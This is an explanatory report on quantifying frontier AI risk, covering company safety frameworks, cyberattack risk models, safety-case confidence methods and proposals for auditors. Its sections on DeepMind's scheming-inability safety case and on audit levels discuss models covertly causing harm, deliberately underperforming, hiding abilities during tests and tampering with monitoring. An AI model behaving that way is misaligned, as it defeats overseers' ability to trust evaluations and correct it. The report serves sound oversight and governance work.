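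Some companies quantified severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But neither company made clear whether it would accept a one in ten chance of such a disaster or only one in ten million.

Numbers were also rare in the thresholds that trigger safeguards. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on this, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI was a partial exception, with a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. No company scored above 10 percent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse. An example of such a target is that attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help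 must succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

The scores cover published commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. SaferAI promotes the kind of risk modeling that the criteria reward, and it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, the absence of an accepted probability from the frameworks does not depend on the scoring, and anyone can check it by reading them.

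A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analyzing and evaluating risk. So companies could improve their governance by copying each other, but better risk analysis may require methods that none of them has adopted.

### A risk model in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose such a method, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks:

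1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow about 560 combinations, so the modelers keep those that are plausible, common in the past or likely to change most with AI.
2. Break each scenario into factors. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack.
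3. Estimate a baseline without AI, using records of past attacks and review by an expert.
4. Choose measurable indicators of a model's abilities. The modelers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work for many models.
5. Ask experts how a model with given abilities would change each factor.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The structure resembles that of a hurricane model, but experts supply much of what weather records and insurance claims supply there.

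Step 5 is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability judgments from specialists when data are lacking. The modelers show an expert a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to build a certain piece of malware if the benchmark task were the hardest one the group's AI model could reliably solve. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident she is that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them.

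This can take up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, and few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one group of human experts, but apparently not those of a second group. Agreement with human experts would not prove that the estimates are right.

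To check the baseline, the modelers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and covered attacks without AI, which he had experience with.

### A worked example

Suppose criminal groups attack small businesses, take over their computer networks and demand payment. All the numbers here are invented.

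| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then disabling the business | 40% | 40% |
| **Chance that an attempt succeeds** | **4%** | **6%** |
| Successful attacks per year | 200 | 540 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
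| **Expected damage per year** | **$100 million** | **$270 million** |

AI adds $170 million a year in this example. No single factor rises by more than half, but the total rises by 170 percent because the increases multiply.

If AI lets each group make 150 attempts a year instead of 75, total damage doubles to $540 million, and the damage added by AI rises from $170 million to $440 million. Under a regulatory limit of $200 million in added damage, the AI model would be acceptable on the first assumption and far over the limit on the second, so a reviewer with limited time should start by checking the number of attempts.

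### From single figures to a probability

Experts will usually be unsure about several factors. Suppose they consider 50, 75 and 150 attempts equally likely, and success rates of 4, 6 and 9 percent equally likely. If the two factors are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, with expected yearly damage ranging from $120 million to $810 million. Two of the nine exceed $500 million, so the modelers could report a 22 percent chance that expected damage is above that amount. A real simulation does the same with thousands of random draws and many more factors.

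The 22 percent chance would be higher if the factors rose and fell together. A model that makes attacks more successful may also make them faster, and criminals have more reason to try when attacks usually work. If the lowest number of attempts always occurred with the lowest success rate, and the highest with the highest, only three combinations would remain. One of the three exceeds $500 million, so the chance would be 33 percent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out some of these connections, including the one between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

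The simulation covers the experts' uncertainty about average damage, not the variation from one year to the next, so the 22 percent is not the chance of a very bad year. A single attack could cost $20 billion even if the average was only $270 million. The modelers say their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events cause much of the harm, and they want such events modeled separately.

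### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that something adds to what would exist without it. In the example, the marginal risk of AI is $170 million a year compared with a world where criminals have no AI. A developer may prefer to compare its model with a world where criminals already use its competitors' models.

Suppose five companies release equally capable models and criminals need only one. The first release adds $170 million a year in harm, and the other four add almost nothing. Once all five are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change little, even though the five together account for the whole $170 million.

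The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored both had clauses on marginal risk. Anthropic's clause allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another company had released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones. The rationale is that a company that holds back alone may lose business without making anyone safer. But if every company follows such a clause, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. A regulator should therefore also ask developers to compare the risk from their model with the risk if no AI were available.

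### Ranges instead of precise probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible disaster into smaller events, estimates the chance of each and combines the estimates. Engineers have used it for nuclear plants and, since the Apollo program, for spacecraft. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into parts with known failure rates, but cannot do this with a modern AI model. They therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands of likelihood and severity, each of which may span a factor of ten, and to give the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

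Murray and colleagues describe the calculation as the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. Invented values of 90, 10 and 1 percent give 0.09 percent, which an assessor would report as a band such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000".

If the limit were one in 100,000, the whole band would be above it and a more precise figure would not matter, but the band could not show whether the risk exceeded a limit of one in 5,000. Bands make it harder to hide weak evidence behind a precise number, but they are most useful when the risk is far from the limit.

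The two methods also search for dangers differently. Wisakanto and colleagues start from a general list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and of the parts of society it could affect, so that assessors look beyond the usual scenarios. Murray's team considers this way of choosing scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. The team's own way of choosing them is easier to manage but favors attacks that resemble past ones.

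### Proposed common thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposed minimum thresholds for all developers. The lowest cyberattack threshold uses a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

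No model from before 2026 had done this. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so its model's stronger result did not trigger anything under that policy.

The proposal's statistical test requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval chosen, a single success is enough. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts would have about a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 63 percent chance in 100. The proposal rightly requires developers to fix the number of attempts in advance, since otherwise they could stay below the threshold by testing less.

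This is still a capability threshold and does not depend on an estimate of harm. A separate calculation, based on the Murray method but using the researchers' own illustrative values, suggests that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them.

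Both figures are very uncertain. They are proportional to an estimate of $500 billion for current yearly damage, which has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. About 73 percent of the added damage comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders probably already use AI heavily. Excluding those crimes entirely would leave about $18 billion, so the researchers' conclusion that the added damage from public access exceeds $1 billion is more reliable than the $68 billion estimate.

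For automated AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold based on speed instead of harm. A model would trigger safeguards if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for three months or more. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's threshold, a year at twice the normal rate, also produces 12 extra months, so the proposal can treat the two as roughly equivalent.

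The two thresholds would still trigger at different times. Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold, but METR estimates the acceleration there at about two, far below the other threshold of five. A minimum that every company already accepts will tend to be close to the least demanding company's threshold.

### Why biological misuse has no numerical threshold

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and concludes that there is too little evidence to set a numerical minimum. Modelers of cyberattacks can correct their estimates against many real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that even the baseline without AI consists largely of expert judgment about hypothetical attackers.

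The existing tests also cover the stages unevenly. Models now do so well on planning questions that those tests no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Much less evidence exists on producing, stabilizing and spreading an agent, which require materials and practical skill. If AI raises the chance of completing the planning from 30 to 90 percent, while the chance of completing the remaining stages stays at 1 in 10,000, the overall chance triples, but only from 3 to 9 in 100,000.

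Anthropic's trials, in which people work on laboratory protocols with and without a model, come closest to covering the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below a signal level of two. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

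The proposal describes a possible future threshold, which might apply when experts' estimates, combined by simulation, showed that AI could plausibly double the chance of a successful attack, with the increase concentrated in the practical stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a standard form. The researchers also warn that AI-designed proteins and automated laboratories are making the practical stages easier, so low estimates for those stages could soon be out of date.

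### Many small questions or one large one?

Modelers can ask experts dozens of narrow questions without asking how much total damage they expect. Critics think experts would do better if modelers described the AI model in detail and asked for the yearly damage directly. Experts could then allow for effects that multiplying the narrow estimates leaves out. For example, if attacks became very profitable, more criminals would join in, while victims would spend more on defense and governments might intervene. If experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree about how the answers combine, which the modelers have decided for them.

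The modelers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that some older research on elicitation supports breaking a question into parts. Two experts may give different totals because they are imagining different attacks. A single total also does not show which step of an attack contributes most, so it helps little in choosing defenses. The modelers accept that errors in combining the answers might cancel out these gains. They would like to try both approaches but have lacked the time and money.

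Murray and colleagues concede part of the objection. Splitting a step into smaller ones can leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for, and the answers may combine into an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

A regulator could easily add the direct question. If the experts expected $600 million in damage and the model produced $270 million, the developer would have to explain the difference. US actuaries already have to check a model's total in a similar way.

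### What modelers still dispute

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants disagreed about how detailed a model should be. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be connected from ten to 45. Estimating all these connections takes data that modelers rarely have, but ignoring them can distort the total risk estimate. Some participants doubted that more detail was worth adding while the evidence remained so poor.

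They were also concerned about scenarios that nobody models. If a developer adds up the risk from nine scenarios and there are fifty, its total is too low even if all nine estimates are right. Many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model's risk exceeds a limit, but it cannot show that the risk is below the limit, which is usually what a developer wants to prove.

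Modelers have no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, but they can test parts of a risk model. If a model predicts that AI will double novices' success rate at one step of a cyberattack, researchers can give some novices access to AI and compare their results with those of novices without it. This would test that one factor but would not validate the final estimate of damage.

Jackson and colleagues also report concerns about using language models as experts. These models are cheap and always available, but they may have the same blind spots as the systems being assessed, and officials may trust them less than people. There was more agreement that regulators should compare several risk models. Two risk models might give very different totals but rank the same safeguard as the most useful. That would help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but not whether it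 had met a numerical limit.

Some participants thought developers should produce the basic risk models and outsiders should challenge them. The paper adds that an organization should not audit a risk model it helped a developer build.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even if the risk estimate is perfect, the decision to release a model also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Two governments could agree that a model would add $170 million a year in damage but disagree about whether better medicine justifies it. Ziosi and colleagues separate the risk analysis stage, which estimates likelihood and consequences, from the risk evaluation stage, which compares the result with criteria for what is acceptable.

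Developers largely make both judgments themselves, even under the EU's code of practice. Under commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies set their own thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Yet Stelling and colleagues found that no company had documented a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance on it.

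Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the level of those limits to policymakers and democratic debate. The British parliamentary committee would have the government set the limits.

This division of labor is right in principle, because people outside the company bear most of the risk and have had no say in it. But whoever makes the estimate can influence the decision. A developer could report average damage and leave out the chance of an extreme event, or compare its model only with competitors' models. A regulator should therefore specify the type of harm, the period and the baseline before developers begin their estimates.

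## Confidence levels in AI safety cases

A developer that quantifies the harm from its model must still persuade a regulator that its reasoning is sound. A safety case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, and some researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence to place in the argument. Their results are too uncertain to use in deciding whether to release a model, but they can show where an argument is weak.

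### A small argument tree

In a safety case, a top claim rests on sub-claims, which rest on evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked with an argument that a model does not add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Part of it concerns new types of attack, which a developer cannot test for in advance. The developer instead undertakes to notice them and withdraw the model quickly. In simplified form, that part looks like this:

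- **Top claim:** The developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
    - *Doubt:* Some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** Staff revise the safety case within five more days.
  - **Sub-claim 3:** The company takes the model offline within one more day.
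    - *Evidence:* The company tested its emergency procedure successfully.
    - *Side-claim:* The test was realistic.
    - *Doubt:* Managers may ignore the procedure under pressure to keep the model running.
  - **Side-claim:** No time passes between one step and the next.

The side-claims state assumptions that would otherwise be implicit. If a warning sits in someone's inbox over a weekend, all three sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false.

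A reviewer can challenge this argument by presenting evidence that a sub-claim is false, by questioning the quality of the evidence for it, or by accepting the evidence but denying that it supports the claim. For example, a successful drill may be weak evidence of what executives would do when a shutdown would cost the company a week's revenue.

### Two places for a probability

AI safety cases often end with an unqualified claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Nobody can be certain of such a claim, because tests only approximate real use and some sub-claims are forecasts about what attackers or executives will do.

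A developer can include a probability in the claim itself, such as that the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1 percent a year, or use one to express confidence in the argument for the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the second use to a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny and has been right in 19 of 20 such forecasts. A developer may have to choose between a strong claim it can support only weakly and a more modest one it can support well.

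The chance that a safety case's argument is wrong can matter far more than the probability stated in its top claim. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of a disaster to one in ten million a year. Suppose a regulator is 95 percent confident in the argument and thinks the yearly chance of a disaster would be one in 1,000 if the argument were wrong. Her overall estimate is then about one in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a smaller number in the top claim would hardly change the estimate.

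### Combining confidence

Barrett and colleagues used a method that the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The developer first checks that the argument is logically valid and well supported. It then searches for doubts, tries to resolve them, and decides whether it can accept those that remain. No one assigns probabilities until these steps are complete.

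For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues chose these illustrative values:

| Sub-claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

They also put 80 percent on the side-claim that there are no delays between steps. Multiplying all the confidence levels gives about 17 percent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts instead. The seven doubts total 150 percent, so this method gives a confidence of zero.

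For the seven-day claim to reach 95 percent confidence by either method, each of the seven inputs would need a confidence of about 99.3 percent. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the seven-day claim is only a small part of a full safety case.

Both methods also penalize thoroughness, because each extra claim that is less than certain lowers the total. A developer could therefore raise its score by leaving a weak step unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but this makes the result depend even more on judgment.

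The method works better for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues supposed that resolving the doubt about detection would raise the detection input from 60 to 85 percent, and that resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise the shutdown input from 80 to 90 percent. The first change raises the total from 17 to 25 percent and the second only to 20 percent, so the developer would gain more from working on detection. When the inputs are multiplied, this ranking does not depend on the other five.

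### Where the numbers come from

Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, because they had no panel of human experts. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst, asked each for a probability, and shared the answers among them over up to five rounds. On 100 questions with known outcomes, the AI panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site.

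Good calibration is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds. If 30 percent of the events on a list happen, someone who answers "30 percent" to every question is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which events are likely.

The panel then judged eight doubts about the cyberattack argument. It gave seven of them a 62 to 73 percent chance of being valid, and ten repeated runs produced similar answers. But copies of the same model can easily repeat the same mistake. The formula also gave the most weight to the copies whose answers varied least between rounds, although a stable answer can reflect a failure to revise as well as knowledge.

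Other numerical methods have proved hard to reproduce. In a 2017 study, Graydon and Holloway tried to repeat the worked examples published by the inventors of several such methods, but had little success or got implausible results, according to Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to avoid these problems because it checks the logic first and combines the numbers cautiously. Even so, they say its absolute values mean little and recommend using it to compare arguments, and Barrett and colleagues agreed after trying it.

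### Four sub-claims at 95 percent

Suppose a top claim depends on four sub-claims all being true, and an assessor is 95 percent confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The chance is higher if the sub-claims tend to fail together.

| How the sub-claims could fail | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| Never more than one at a time | 80% |
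| Independently | 81% |
| Partly together: a 3% chance that one shared cause makes all four false | 89% |
| Always together | 95% |

Independence is therefore close to the worst case. In practice, sub-claims often share causes of failure; for example, the same team and budget might support both monitoring and shutdown. Multiplying their probabilities would then make the argument look weaker than it is.

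This holds only if each 95 percent already allows for the shared cause. Suppose the assessor assumed that the model had not hidden its abilities during testing. If there is a 10 percent chance that it had, and this would make all four sub-claims false, the combined confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.81, or about 73 percent, which is lower than any figure in the table.

Dependence has the opposite effect when a developer offers two arguments and needs only one to succeed. Two independent arguments, each held with 95 percent confidence, have a one in 400 chance of both failing, but that chance rises to one in 20 if they share the same flaw.

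Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has this structure. DeepMind argued that a model would have to be both very stealthy and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm covertly, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Barrett also led an outside review of this case (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests measured essentially the same ability. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, which could undermine both branches of the argument at once.

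### Words or numbers?

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who write safety cases for a living, whom they found through professional contacts in industries that already use safety cases. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and one had a positive opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system.

Some people feared that managers would trust a baseless number because engineers' numbers are usually reliable. One expected that a regulator who heard "86 percent" would ask for proof, and that mathematics would then sidetrack the discussion. Quantifying confidence also takes considerable work, since a large industrial safety case can have around 500 elements and some methods need two or more inputs for each.

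The practitioners relied on other people's scrutiny instead. All 19 used independent or peer review, and 12 deliberately searched for doubts. One said that when his company first tried such a search, it found about 25 problems it had missed in earlier safety cases.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also used words to express confidence, grading evidence as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked strong stealth abilities on DeepMind's own tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

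These grades depend on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the model fails a test for it. She thinks a model without the ability would fail 90 percent of the time and a model with it 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the test is poor. The failure should then raise her confidence that the model lacks the ability from 50 to 60 percent. A colleague who put the second figure at 20 percent would be 82 percent confident. The reviewers declined to publish such figures because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

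A developer can also count the doubts about its safety case and report how many it has resolved, such as eight out of ten. This count is easy to understand and can show progress, but resolving eight out of ten doubts does not mean there is an 80 percent chance that the system is safe. The two remaining doubts might be serious enough to invalidate the safety case, and a developer could improve the count by listing and resolving trivial doubts.

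Verbal grades also have a serious weakness, because nobody knows how to combine them. An argument with seven "strongly supported" steps might reassure a regulator, but if each step has a 93 percent chance of holding and the steps are independent, the chance that all seven hold is only about 60 percent. Numerical grades show how these doubts accumulate and let a developer check which one matters most.

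The practitioners' objections are convincing against a single overall figure, but much less convincing against using numbers to check the argument. A regulator could reasonably ask for a written judgment on each step of the argument and a calculation showing how the conclusion changes under different values. If the regulator wants a probability of harm, Bloomfield and Rushby advise making it part of the claim and arguing for it explicitly.

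### Criticism from older safety engineering

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea but too little of the practice.

Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases, which mostly explain why a finished model is safe to release, often on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers justify decisions from the first design until the aircraft leaves service, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A comparable case for an AI model would cover choices such as removing dangerous biology from the training data. Feakins and colleagues warn that a document written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve what the company has already decided.

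They also find technical faults. The cyberattack template that Barrett's team used links evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new attacks, without an argument connecting the two. Barrett's more detailed tree fills in some of the missing steps. None of the AI safety-case work that Feakins and colleagues cite had gone through formal peer review.

The criticism about timing is persuasive, though AI developers would find it harder to act on than aircraft makers would. An aerospace engineer knows why a stronger part makes an engine safer, while an AI developer often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behavior. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI.

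### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $30 million a year and reduce expected harm by $20 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under the British test, the developer would probably have to adopt it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the safeguard cost $2 billion, or 100 times the benefit, the developer could refuse.

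Feakins and colleagues suggest that this test would help with the most extreme AI risks. If human extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a tiny chance of it produces an infinite risk, and no model could ever meet a limit on risk. The test instead lets a company go ahead once further precautions would cost far too much for what they achieve.

However, this still requires the numbers that are so hard to find. If the harm is infinite, any safeguard that slightly reduces its probability has an infinite benefit, so no cost is disproportionate. The developer must therefore put a finite value on the harm and estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

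The test is more useful for ordinary decisions. A regulator can ask which further precautions a developer considered and why it rejected them, and can judge many of the answers without knowing the total risk. For example, a developer would have trouble justifying a decision not to run an inexpensive monitor on its internal models.

### Assumptions, reviewers and signatures

In older industries, standards require companies to do more work to prevent more serious failures. ISO 26262 does this for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. No such standard supports AI developers' capability thresholds, and in 2025 Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in AI safety cases.

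Established practice also requires companies to record their assumptions. They keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the causes and the consequences, and they assess the risk that remains after precautions. AI researchers have adopted part of this practice. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues assumes that the model will later improve only by a limited amount, and the developer must write a new safety case if the model improves more than that.

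DeepMind's safety case was clearer than most about its argument and its weaknesses, but DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers had no hazard log or analysis of confidence from the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind used the document to decide on a release or wrote it only as research, so the missing material may exist elsewhere.

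Outside review of AI safety cases is possible but still depends on developers' willingness. This review took six people a combined total of about four months of full-time work. Their contact with DeepMind was limited to some clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft.

Safety cases differ most from the actuarial model in who signs them. Actuaries sign their own work, but the outside reviewers recommend that the company, not named employees, be the author of a safety case, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticize a colleague's work. The two approaches can be combined if the company writes the safety case and a named person accepts the risk. Established safety engineering has a similar role, the "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

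Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the evaluator sign a judgment, which they call a sentencing statement. In a sample from Barrett and colleagues, the evaluator states that she understands the system, has actively looked for doubts and has identified what evidence could prove the claim wrong. The statement resembles an actuary's opinion, except that no professional body would discipline her for signing it carelessly.

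A newer proposal addresses whether the person making the decision understands the safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They want the decision-maker to complete a "Personal Understanding Statement", stating that she understands the system, the safety argument and the decision well enough to make it. She would have to show that she can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and revise her view when challenged. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. They drafted a statement and tests of understanding for a fictional robot maker, but have not yet tried the tests on a real decision-maker.

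## Proposals for auditors and licensed assessors of frontier AI

Today, most people who check an AI developer's risk claims either work for the developer or see only what it chooses to show them. Researchers, an advocacy group and some companies have proposed ways to change this. They broadly agree that outsiders should examine the evidence, but disagree about whether those outsiders should be civil servants or private firms. Most of the proposals put the main duties on organizations, whereas actuaries have duties as individuals.

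### What an AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Private auditors, under public oversight, would verify what developers say about safety and security, and would judge the companies' practices against laws, industry standards and the companies' own policies. Some of the coauthors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if the plan succeeded.

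The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behavior, including loss of control; theft or sabotage of models and data; and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's laws do not cover the last.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead readers about the company's total risk. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. But the company's engineers may use a stronger internal model with fewer safeguards and access to more tools, or thieves might copy the chatbot's model from a poorly protected server and run it without any safeguards.

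A finding can also go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter. Auditors should therefore list the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. An actuary gives the date through which she considered data, but an AI auditor would also have to say which later changes would invalidate her work.

### Four levels of assurance

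Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the lower levels, the auditor takes more of what the company tells her on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks | Questions to the model and some confidential documents | False statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal data, logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas she did not sample; determined concealment | $1 million or more |
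| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any concern | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and, in the near term, the second level for the most advanced ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the earliest audits at the first level. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

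The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in her conclusion, not how safe the company is. She could conclude with high assurance that the company's safeguards are poor.

Even the highest level would not solve the problem of estimating rare harms. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 10,000, partly because its experts expect ten groups to try to misuse the model. The auditors could establish that the developer ran the tests it described, hid no other models and reported the experts' answers accurately. But they would know no better than the experts whether ten groups or 100 will try, and 100 would raise the chance to about one in 1,000.

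In one of the paper's sample conclusions, the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. This resembles an actuary's opinion that reserves are reasonable, but actuaries have professional standards for the analysis behind such opinions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors lack generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough.

### Access to confidential material

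To limit leaks, auditors might work at the developer's offices or on devices it monitors, and let only part of their team see the most sensitive material. Florida's reviewers handle hurricane modelers' trade secrets in a similar way. Secrecy would also protect the auditors' tests, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavorable conclusion. At the highest levels, they would also look for things the company had not mentioned. For example, they could compare its total computing power with the work it had disclosed, to see whether it might have secretly trained a large model.

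The company's board and relevant executives would get the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed to be fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over redactions, whereas Anthropic could decide alone what to remove from METR's November assessment.

### Government examiners or private auditors

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would give government the main role. Its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on unspecified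 criteria, and it wants published rules and court review instead.

Examiners would ask whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers might eventually help with compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy, because that judgment also shapes future standards. ARI expects officials to have enough skill for the compliance work but probably not enough time as the number of developers and risks grows. It describes three phases:

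1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. In each risk area, such as cyberattacks, the government and a private verifier both examine the developer. The developer chooses the verifier.
3. The developer chooses one verifier and the government assigns another.

Work in a risk area would move to private verifiers only after an official had certified that there were enough of them. Work on cyberattacks could therefore reach the third phase while the government still did all the work on biological risks. The government would always do some of the examinations in every area.

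If two examiners reached markedly different conclusions, the regulator would investigate. A developer that found a lenient examiner would risk having that examiner's conclusions compared with those of an examiner it had not chosen. Insurance regulators do not automatically get this comparison, because an insurer normally files only one actuary's opinion.

However, these examiners would mostly not check probability claims. ARI wants thresholds to refer to a model's behavior or test results, so a developer could comply without estimating how likely a disaster is.

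*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends that government take part directly in the most critical tests. It compares nine audit regimes, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and radio devices. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous and too numerous for that, so private auditors do most of the auditing and officials oversee them.

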